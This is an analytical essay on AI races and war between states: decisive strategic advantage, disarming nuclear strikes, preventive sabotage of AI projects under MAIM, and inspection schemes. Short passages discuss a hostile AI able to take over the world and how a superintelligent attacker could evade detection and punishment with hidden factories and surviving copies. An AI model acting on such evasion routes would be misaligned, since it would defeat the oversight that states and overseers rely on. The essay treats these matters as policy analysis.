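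Even accurate scores would not measure military advantage. The tests mostly cover skills like mathematics and programming, and a model's rank doesn't show how well it could track a submarine. Frequent changes at the top may only mean that American companies keep overtaking one another, so they are weak evidence about the gap between countries. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, and a government with access to those could be further ahead than the rankings suggest.

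Two countries with the same AI model won't have equal power if one has far more chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's strength will depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how good its AI is. A rival with the leader's model but a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

It is also unclear how big a lead would have to be to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one only slightly behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise rejects the idea that reaching some threshold a week before a rival would bring supremacy.

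### What would widen a lead, and what would close it?

AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leader automates its research and becomes ten times faster, and its rival does the same four months later. In those four months, the leader makes 40 months' progress at the old pace. If it becomes 100 times faster instead, it makes about 33 years' progress, the kind of gap Kokotajlo thought decisive. The leader would still be only four months ahead on the calendar, so it would have to act quickly.

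Many researchers take a speed-up of this size seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite forecasts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues add that the early stages may already be visible, since coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

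Automating only part of the research would not be enough. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about a third faster. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

Most of the gain would therefore come late. Going from 80% to 90% automation would double the speed of research, so even if early gains are modest, progress could speed up sharply once AI takes over the parts that people still do. OpenAI said in 2025 that it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

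Secrecy would help a leader keep its advantage, but a rival that stole the trained model would gain the leader's automated researchers and everything they had discovered so far. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Kokotajlo guesses that leaks will not speed up nearly as much as research does, so a decisive strategic advantage is probably more likely this time than in past technological revolutions. He is unsure whether this is enough to offset the effect he had overlooked.

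*The three main doctrines* quotes the RAND researcher Joel Predd, who says AI may at some point let the leader hold its lead indefinitely rather than for a temporary window.

### From better AI to better weapons

A lead in AI can be turned into cyberweapons faster than into other weapons, because cyberweapons don't need factories and most of the work of making one is finding flaws in programs, which a model can do.

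Fearon stresses this delay in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. An AI might have a brilliant idea for making drones work in swarms, but people still have to build the production lines. Armed forces also have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the result, and different parts of the organization want different things. He thinks the main military benefit may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient. He also guesses that AI will favor defense in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can detect them.

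Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects the industrial advantage to be large. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. He cites the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending and administration another 21 to 22%. AI could do most of that work.

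Those accounts don't by themselves support Pimpale's tenfold reduction. Even if research and administration cost nothing, costs would still be 31 to 51% of today's, so the rest of the saving has to come from production. Pimpale replies that components are also expensive largely because of engineering work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This argument is reasonable for specialized parts made in small numbers, but it applies less well to fuel, metal and test sites.

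Deterrence depends on how much the attacker must spend to cancel out each new weapon its rival builds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Cutting the interceptor's cost tenfold would only make the two equal. In the version where missile defense becomes a bargain, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The figures are illustrative, but they show that even a very large industrial lead might not be enough, particularly as a rival can add decoys that cost much less than missiles.

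### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of military lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's infrastructure with cyberweapons or defeat its forces with better drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape that retaliation as well. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might create such a monopoly by making the ocean "transparent" so that submarines cannot hide, by pinpointing every mobile missile launcher, or by producing a missile defense that stops any remaining missiles.

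Finding submarines is probably the hardest of these tasks. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why in a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater.

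Pimpale is more confident in satellites. Their radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in some conditions, and lasers might detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface if the sky is clear. He concedes that following submarines continuously would take underwater drones. Winter-Levy doubts that enough drones could operate for long enough, especially near the Russian and Chinese coasts, where those countries' submarines tend to stay and their navies could sabotage the drones. Fearon mentions an even simpler way to avoid being tracked in a footnote to his chapter, which is to put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, Lake Qinghai or Lake Superior.

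Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Intelligence agencies already collect more images than their analysts can study, and AI could search those images for trucks whose size and speed are well known. But Lalwani notes that the defender can hang netting over roads and build decoys, neither of which requires advanced AI. Nuclear command networks are harder to judge from outside. AI-assisted hacking might delay an order to retaliate, though British submarines carry sealed instructions in case their government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically.

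Missile defense matters because it would let an attacker succeed even if its first strike missed some of the rival's missiles. Suppose the rival has 300 nuclear missiles, and each survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Missiles destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 3 | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
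| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |

A strike and a defense that each fail one time in ten would together let through one missile in a hundred, the same share as a strike alone that fails one time in a hundred. To be fairly safe, the attacker needs both an almost perfect strike and a good defense. Against a country with only 30 missiles, though, the rates in the third row would give a 97% chance that none arrives. AI could therefore make small nuclear powers vulnerable long before it threatened Russia or the United States.

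Real failures would be correlated. One good decoy design could save dozens of launchers, and a submarine that escapes may carry many warheads. The attacker also can't measure its success rates, because it can't rehearse the operation against the real target. This is Fearon's central objection. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that have to work together the first time, and he does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

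Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small devices into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a shield that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

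A third source of doubt is an unpublished manuscript by Coates. According to Patell and Guest, it concludes that technical conditions make sole possession of powerful AI unlikely to yield a DSA. Outsiders cannot yet check the reasoning. Coates also uses the stricter definition of a DSA, so the conclusion does not rule out a brief lead that its holder uses before it ends.

These objections are strongest if a government would attack only when it expected no retaliation at all. American policy has long had a lesser goal, which strategists call damage limitation. On this view, destroying most of a rival's weapons is worthwhile even if some survive, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academic theorists disagree, since a tenth of Russia's weapons could still devastate the United States. A government guided by damage limitation could be tempted to attack well before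 AI made an attack safe. Winter-Levy still thinks a planned attack is unlikely, because leaders know what nuclear war would look like and have only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean.

### Would control follow?

Pimpale assumes that a disarmed country would have to surrender, since the attacker could destroy it with its remaining weapons. But the United States had nuclear weapons and still lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents that had none. Winter-Levy uses these cases to show that technological dominance does not automatically bring political control. They are imperfect parallels, because the United States did not think its survival was at stake in either war, and a government that had just fought a nuclear war might be much more ruthless.

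The attacker might also settle for less than governing the defeated country. In the earlier example, Alder only had to keep Birch weak for about six years to gain from attacking. Keeping a defeated state from rebuilding its arsenal takes inspectors and a credible threat, not a full occupation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If it worked, lasting control would be easier, but they don't test this, and controlling a hostile foreign population is harder than watching one's own.

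If the rival keeps its nuclear weapons, control is much less likely. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they have not been able to make it give up its bombs. On Fearon's account, a contest between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the side that is stronger. Subnuclear dominance might win a border dispute or a distant island, but a state whose survival was at stake could keep accepting more risk.

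### How long could the window stay open?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that windows could open if AI advances faster than rivals adapt. In a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the US advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

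Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison of attack and defense times also gives the length of a window. If the leader needs *B* months after a breakthrough to put a new weapon into service, and its rival notices after *N* months and needs another *D* to protect its forces, the window lasts

*N* + *D* − *B*

months, or never opens if this is below zero.

If the weapon is a huge network of satellites and interceptors, *B* might be 60 months. The rival would see the launches after perhaps 12 months and could build decoys and more missiles in another 24. The rival would be safe two years before the network was ready.

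Software that finds launchers in existing satellite images is different, because nobody outside would see a change. Suppose the leader needs two months to put it into service, and the rival learns what is possible only when its own AI reaches the same level, four months after the leader's. If the rival then needs three more months to hide its launchers better, the window lasts five months, from the end of month two to the end of month seven. During that time the leader would have to convince itself that the software worked, plan an attack and decide to carry it out. Winter-Levy expects institutions to stay slow to do this even if technology changes overnight.

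How long the window stays open depends on whether quick fixes work. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that major nuclear systems take a very long time to replace. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If the rival in the satellite case needed 11 years to build a new kind of submarine, instead of two to build decoys, the window would stay open for seven years. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that progress has so far been slow enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, but that automated military research might move too fast for them to do so.

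The leader could also keep improving its weapon while the rival was hiding from the first version. If each new decoy fooled the software for only a few weeks, the window would last as long as the lead in AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the hiders to stay ahead, because they only have to create doubt, while the attacker has to remove it for every weapon at the same moment. Their argument is strong if the leader's AI is somewhat better than its rivals', but weaker if it is decades ahead. A leader would get that far ahead only if research sped up enormously before its rivals could copy or steal the method.

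## Would states attack to stop a rival's AI project?

A rival that can't copy or steal the leader's AI could try to destroy the project building it, as Birch might bomb Alder's laboratory before the sensor works. Such an attack is preventive in the terms used here, though much of the writing on AI calls it preemptive.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

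Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this and care above all about survival. But a government that believes these things can't let a rival finish first, so if it can't win the race, it has reason to attack the rival's project before it is complete. They argue that anyone who uses these assumptions to justify a race must also accept that it risks war, though they don't claim that the assumptions are true.

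An attacker would probably try to keep the war limited, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear weapons. It would only have to do enough damage to eliminate the leading state's advantage. Non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker may think they carry less risk of full-scale retaliation. Advocates of racing also give rivals reason for fear. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

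Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. It might hide its progress, but construction, energy use and the movements of researchers would reveal a project of that size. Or its rivals might expect to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. A rival that can steal the leader's research also has less need to attack, but better security would remove the option of theft.

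Katzke and Futerman think only very rapid progress could be decisive, because rivals would have time to catch up with a gradual lead or interfere with it. But very rapid progress gives rivals less warning. They could see data centers being built, but attacking then would mean starting a war based on a forecast. Even a rival that sees the danger and expects to lose the race might hold back because it thinks an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war.

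Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing, so it holds back if *q* is above 1/9.

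In another of their examples, holding back requires much more trust. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The more dangerous a government thinks its own project is, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back.

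### Turning the danger into a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who described how AI might produce a "strategic monopoly", also proposed using the incentive to attack as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, each power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let its rival dominate it. If both expected this, neither would gain much by starting such a project.

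The threatened measures escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, then try covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centers, physical strikes on the centers or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

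*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies deterrence theory to this proposal. The state making the threat must set a red line that its rival can't reach dominance without crossing. It must be able to explain the line, observe whether the rival has crossed it, and carry out the threat. The rival must also believe that the state is willing to carry it out. The threatened harm has to outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's government has to respond to such calculations.

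Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, test MAIM against the conditions that made MAD effective and find most of them missing or doubtful. Under MAD, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim sees it coming and knows who fired, and its retaliation will almost certainly get through. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state would disrupt the rival's project before it became dangerous, and the prospect of disruption could deter even if nobody could tell who was responsible. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. This answers the objection about attribution, but the Iran comparison helps their case less, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

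### Red lines and warning time

The main red line Hendrycks and his colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human involvement. Critics reply that companies automate research gradually. If AI does 60% of the work one year, 70% the next and 80% the year after, there may be no day when a rival can say the line has been crossed. MIRI adds that training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, when even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do and can keep improving it after training.

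According to Hendrycks and Khoja, deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If all other communication fails, a state can use mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. The power grid is a favorable example, though, because everyone can see whether it is working. With AI research, the two sides may disagree about what a project is doing as well as about what response it justifies.

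MIRI takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would reach superintelligence before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. If a government needs ten weeks to notice a recursion, confirm it and sabotage it, it has time to stop one that takes six months but not one that takes six weeks. A government that can't tell which it faces has a reason to act before the recursion begins.

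Moving the red line earlier would leave more time. MIRI suggests drawing it at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centers, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that earlier lines may prove necessary. But building a data center is now an ordinary commercial activity, so attacking someone for crossing an earlier line is harder to justify.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's authors acknowledge. False alarms show why this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of real recursions, but when there is none they still raise an alarm 10% of the time. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

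0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1),

or about 32%. A government that attacked at every alarm would be mistaken two times out of three.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race itself rather than MAIM. They are right that governments would fear each other's projects even without MAIM. But a policy that made sabotage a normal response to alarms could lead to more mistaken attacks, and MAIM would have to deter enough dangerous projects to make up for them.

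Supporters of deterrence by sabotage hope that the threat will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to make the threat. Espionage could supply some of that information at first. IAPS thinks American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to keep China from following their technical progress.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

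Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets today. The leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A similar attack on AI chips would have to work on different designs at many sites, and the operators could cut the power before it spread. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

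A delay may be enough, however, if the lead is short. Suppose the leader is 12 months from superintelligence, its rival is 18 months away, and research speed is proportional to the number of working chips. If the rival destroys 11% of the leader's chips, the leader's project takes about six weeks longer. If it destroys a third of them and prevents their replacement, the project takes 18 months, as long as the rival's. But the former leader then has just as much reason to sabotage its rival. Attacks by both sides could delay superintelligence without settling who gets it first. Hendrycks and Khoja would count some delay as a success, since they want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years while states build a more stable arrangement.

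Leaders could also make their projects harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers may be able to divide training among many places or hide it in underground centers. A reply posted below their article, in defense of MAIM, suggests that a state could threaten to attack any rival that starts building a large underground data center. Building underground can then bring an attack forward, because the site would be vulnerable while workers were digging it and much safer afterwards. The threatening state would have to attack during construction, perhaps years before the site held any dangerous AI.

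### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state that threatens sabotage also has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might therefore treat a Chinese threat as a bluff.

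Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy to show that vague threats can deter. But if the fear of nuclear retaliation protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centers, which would make MAIM less credible.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government that gives up its AI program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded. If sabotage works half the time, a government that defies the threat keeps half the program's value on average, while one that obeys keeps nothing. The threat then works only if defiance also brings other harm at least as large as that half, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI warns that relying on this kind of punishment would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

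A state using MAIM need not demand that a rival give up its whole AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a state that complies can continue with safer ones. Suppose the safer methods are worth 40% as much as the full program, and sabotage has a 50% chance of destroying both. Defiance is then worth 50% of the full program on average, so further losses of just over 10% of the program's value are enough to deter it. This works only if the safer methods can't themselves lead to dominance.

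They argue that the threat is useful even against a state that won't stop. That state has to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses inspections and ignores milder sabotage, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

Rivals may not see the threat as defensive. Rehman and his colleagues call it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging such a project is self-defense. But supporters also present MAIM as a way for the United States to stay ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article supporting MAIM, describes it as a framework designed "to maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. China is unlikely to accept limits presented that way.

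### How likely is an attack?

Adding the risk of nuclear war to the earlier example of a power that attacks only out of fear shows how these disputes fit together. Suppose Birch is deciding whether to attack Alder's AI project. If Birch leaves the project alone, there is a chance *D* that Alder will use it to defeat Birch. An attack has a chance *e* of starting a nuclear war and, if there is no such war, a chance *s* of stopping the project for good. As before, independence is worth 1 and defeat 0, and nuclear war is also worth 0. Waiting is then worth 1 − *D*, and attacking is worth (1 − *e*)[1 − (1 − *s*)*D*]. Birch does better to attack when

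*D* > *e*/[1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)].

The table shows how large *D* has to be.

| Chance that the attack stops the project | 10% chance of nuclear war | 30% chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 68% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | 11% | 32% |

If Birch considers nuclear war twice as bad as defeat, all these figures double. With a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance of nuclear war, Birch would then not attack even if it were certain that Alder's project would defeat it.

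Governments probably disagree most about *D*. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, examines what shapes the pressure for preventive war. Burdette and Demelash find the danger greatest if leaders believe that AI will transform the balance of power, but their overall estimate of the risk is among the lowest in this debate. Government advisers who convince leaders that superintelligence is close may make them more careful with their own projects, but this also gives those leaders a reason to attack a rival's.

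Rendall and colleagues think many leaders are not yet convinced that superintelligence is a serious prospect. It is still only theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency makes preventive war less likely, but they worry it will also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. Citing Burdette and Demelash, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

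China's leaders may be especially hard to convince. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that put *D* at 5% would not attack in any of the cases in the table.

Some AI forecasters are much more pessimistic. They assume that once AI has automated most AI research, the state with the best AI will improve it fastest, so its lead will keep growing until it has a DSA. If progress is predictable, or visible to rivals, they expect the states that are behind to eventually see that waiting means total defeat, and to attack at that point. In the model, *D* is then close to 100%, which is high enough to justify an attack in every case in the table. But this conclusion holds only if the rival's leaders are as confident as the forecasters and consider nuclear war at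 most slightly worse than defeat.

These forecasters think war is more likely when rivals can see the leader's AI project, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want more visibility to keep the peace. Visibility helps to prevent a war if the leader would stop when threatened, but if the leader would carry on regardless, rivals can use what they see to decide when to attack.

War games give some support to the view that states would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite one in which states that were falling behind regularly used military force. But people who play these games have already accepted that AI will transform the world. The games therefore show what leaders might do if they believed in superintelligence, but are little evidence of whether leaders will believe in it.

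Those beliefs could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think states might do so again rather than let a rival gain a DSA. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Leaders who had dismissed the danger for years might then have only weeks to decide how to respond. In 1962 Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike, and a government alarmed about a rival's AI might also look for a lesser measure, perhaps a cyberattack.

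A country with little AI of its own might also attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Russia can't expect to win the race, so it would gain nothing by waiting for its own project to succeed. At least one analyst has argued that the United States, a leader in AI, should also consider striking Chinese data centers if China came close to reaching AGI first.

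Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it did so during a wider conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. Similarly, states have struck nuclear programs mostly during wars that began for other reasons.

War might instead begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war. China could cut off the island's exports without striking American territory, and it already claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. A blockade would leave the United States with the chips it already had, so it would do little to slow a nearly finished project and more to slow one that still needed several years' supply. This gives a government worried about AI a reason to act early.

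## What could remove the incentive to attack?

Each of these reasons to attack depends on quantities that governments can try to change. In the earlier example of a leader about to lose its lead, attacking was worth 8 to Alder, while the best peace was worth only 6.4. The table shows how much each quantity would have to change, if the others stayed the same, before Birch could offer Alder a peace worth as much as attacking.

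| Quantity | In the example | Needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's chance of winning now | 90% | 74% or less |
| What fighting costs Alder | 1 | 2.6 or more |
| Alder's chance of winning next year | 50% | 68% or more |
| Share of the revenue that a victor can collect | 100% | 88% or less |
| What Birch can hand over now, beyond this year's revenue | 0 | 1.6 or more |

The last row is really about promises, because Birch has to pay in advance only if Alder can't trust it to pay later.

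### Making an attack likely to fail

Forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate lower Alder's chance of winning and increase the harm it would suffer by attacking. Several kinds of force are better than one, because Alder has to defeat them all. If it has an 80% chance of disabling Birch's mobile launchers and an independent 80% chance of disabling its submarines, it has only a 64% chance of disabling both, which is below the 74% in the table.

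This protection fails if one advance, such as better AI analysis of sensor data, exposes both kinds of force. Alder's chance would then be close to 80% again. Building new forces also takes time, which gives Alder a reason to strike before they are ready.

Birch has to protect its society as well as its missiles. It can retaliate if only one kind of force survives, but to prevent a takeover it has to block every route. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI systems that reliably do what their controllers want could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over the world. They recommend combining many imperfect defenses in computer security, biosecurity and physical infrastructure, so that one may stop an attack that another misses. But an attacker may need to succeed in only one domain. If defenders have a 95% chance of holding each of five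 domains, and the outcomes are independent, they have only a 77% chance of holding all five.

Barten and Martin also expect the law to hold defenders back. A hostile AI can break into servers and spend stolen money, while the owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does. The defensive AI would have advantages such as lawfully obtained money and the cooperation of the authorities, but its limits would depend on who ran it. A private company's AI could do little outside its clients' systems, and a police AI could act only on its own territory, after someone had broken the law. An army's AI could act abroad, but a rival power might treat this as an act of war.

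They conclude that the balance between offense and defense remains uncertain. In a comment on their post, Seth Herd argues that such defenses would not work against AI that can innovate and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects the defenses to improve safety for months or years, which would be valuable mainly if governments used that time to arrange something more durable.

### Making attackers pay

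An intruder in a computer system may need to make many moves unnoticed, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. Some security specialists call this the attacker's dilemma, in contrast to the common saying in their field that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. In 2026, writers on AI forums suggested that rival powers could deliberately create the same dilemma by making attacks easy to detect and reliably punishing them.

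Suppose that an attack would gain Alder *G*, that Birch has a chance *δ* of detecting it in time to stop it, and that Alder would then suffer a punishment *P*. Alder attacks if

(1 − *δ*)*G* > *δP*.

If each step in preparing an attack has a 5% chance of being discovered, a plan with five steps has a 23% chance of discovery, and the punishment must be about 3.4 times the gain to deter it. A plan with 50 steps has a 92% chance of discovery, so a punishment one-twelfth the size of the gain is enough. Large operations also involve many people, any of whom might expose the plan. Birch can add to Alder's doubts by hiding how much it can detect.

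Hendrycks and colleagues propose threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project. Their proposal relies on similar reasoning, as does the hope that a coalition would punish an aggressor.

Critics reply that a superintelligent attacker might escape both detection and punishment. It would not need human accomplices who could betray it. It could build factories underground or in space, where rivals couldn't watch them, and keep copies of itself that would survive retaliation. It might also invent a weapon whose preparation included nothing anyone knew to look for. If *δ* falls to 1%, the formula requires a punishment 99 times the gain. A power that has disarmed everyone else may face no punishment at all.

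An attacker's dilemma is therefore a good remedy for leads that fall short of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), when the victim or its allies can still hit back. It might also help prevent a DSA if rivals could detect the preparations early, while the leader was still vulnerable.

### Slowing the shifts in power

The third row of the table shows that Alder's chance of winning can fall from 90% to 68% without causing war, so rivals don't have to prevent every shift in the balance of power. They could keep shifts small by sharing new technology or by agreeing to advance at the same pace.

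*AI 2040* is the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo heads, published the scenario in July 2026. Under Plan A, the course the group recommends, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. New AI research takes place in data centers that publish what they do, so companies in several countries can catch up with the leader. Governments can also see what their rivals are training and object to it.

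*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the group's explanation of why China might agree to the deal. China is well behind in the scenario, and being behind becomes more frightening as AI becomes more powerful. The leader has less reason to accept, because it would give up its lead. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries that if the deal broke down, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is today. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

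Any such deal needs inspection, but inspection can make an attack easier. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but their government may also learn from them where to strike. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

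The earlier condition for a first strike shows when no inspection scheme can work. If Alder and Birch would each lose 0.1 from a war, peace can survive only if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by at most 20 percentage points. Suppose the two are equally strong, and full inspection would raise the first striker's chance from 50% to 70%, with the increase proportional to the level of inspection. At half of full inspection, a side would have a 60% chance if it struck first and a 40% chance if it struck second, so half is the most they can safely allow. If detecting cheating takes 60% of full inspection, no level is both high enough to detect cheating and low enough to be safe.

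Better technology can make an agreement verifiable if it lets rivals check compliance while revealing less about their other activities. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers that satellites could count, so neither had to admit inspectors. Satellites can also easily spot data centers, but not the programs running inside them.

In Plan A, the data centers that only answer users' questions remain private, and slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training new models. The training centers keep almost nothing secret except the finished models, which leaves less for inspectors to steal. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group thinks a secret project using the rest would need more than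 a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

Friedman answers in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side must still trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary monitoring systems don't exist, and that core work on inspection has not started or is behind schedule.

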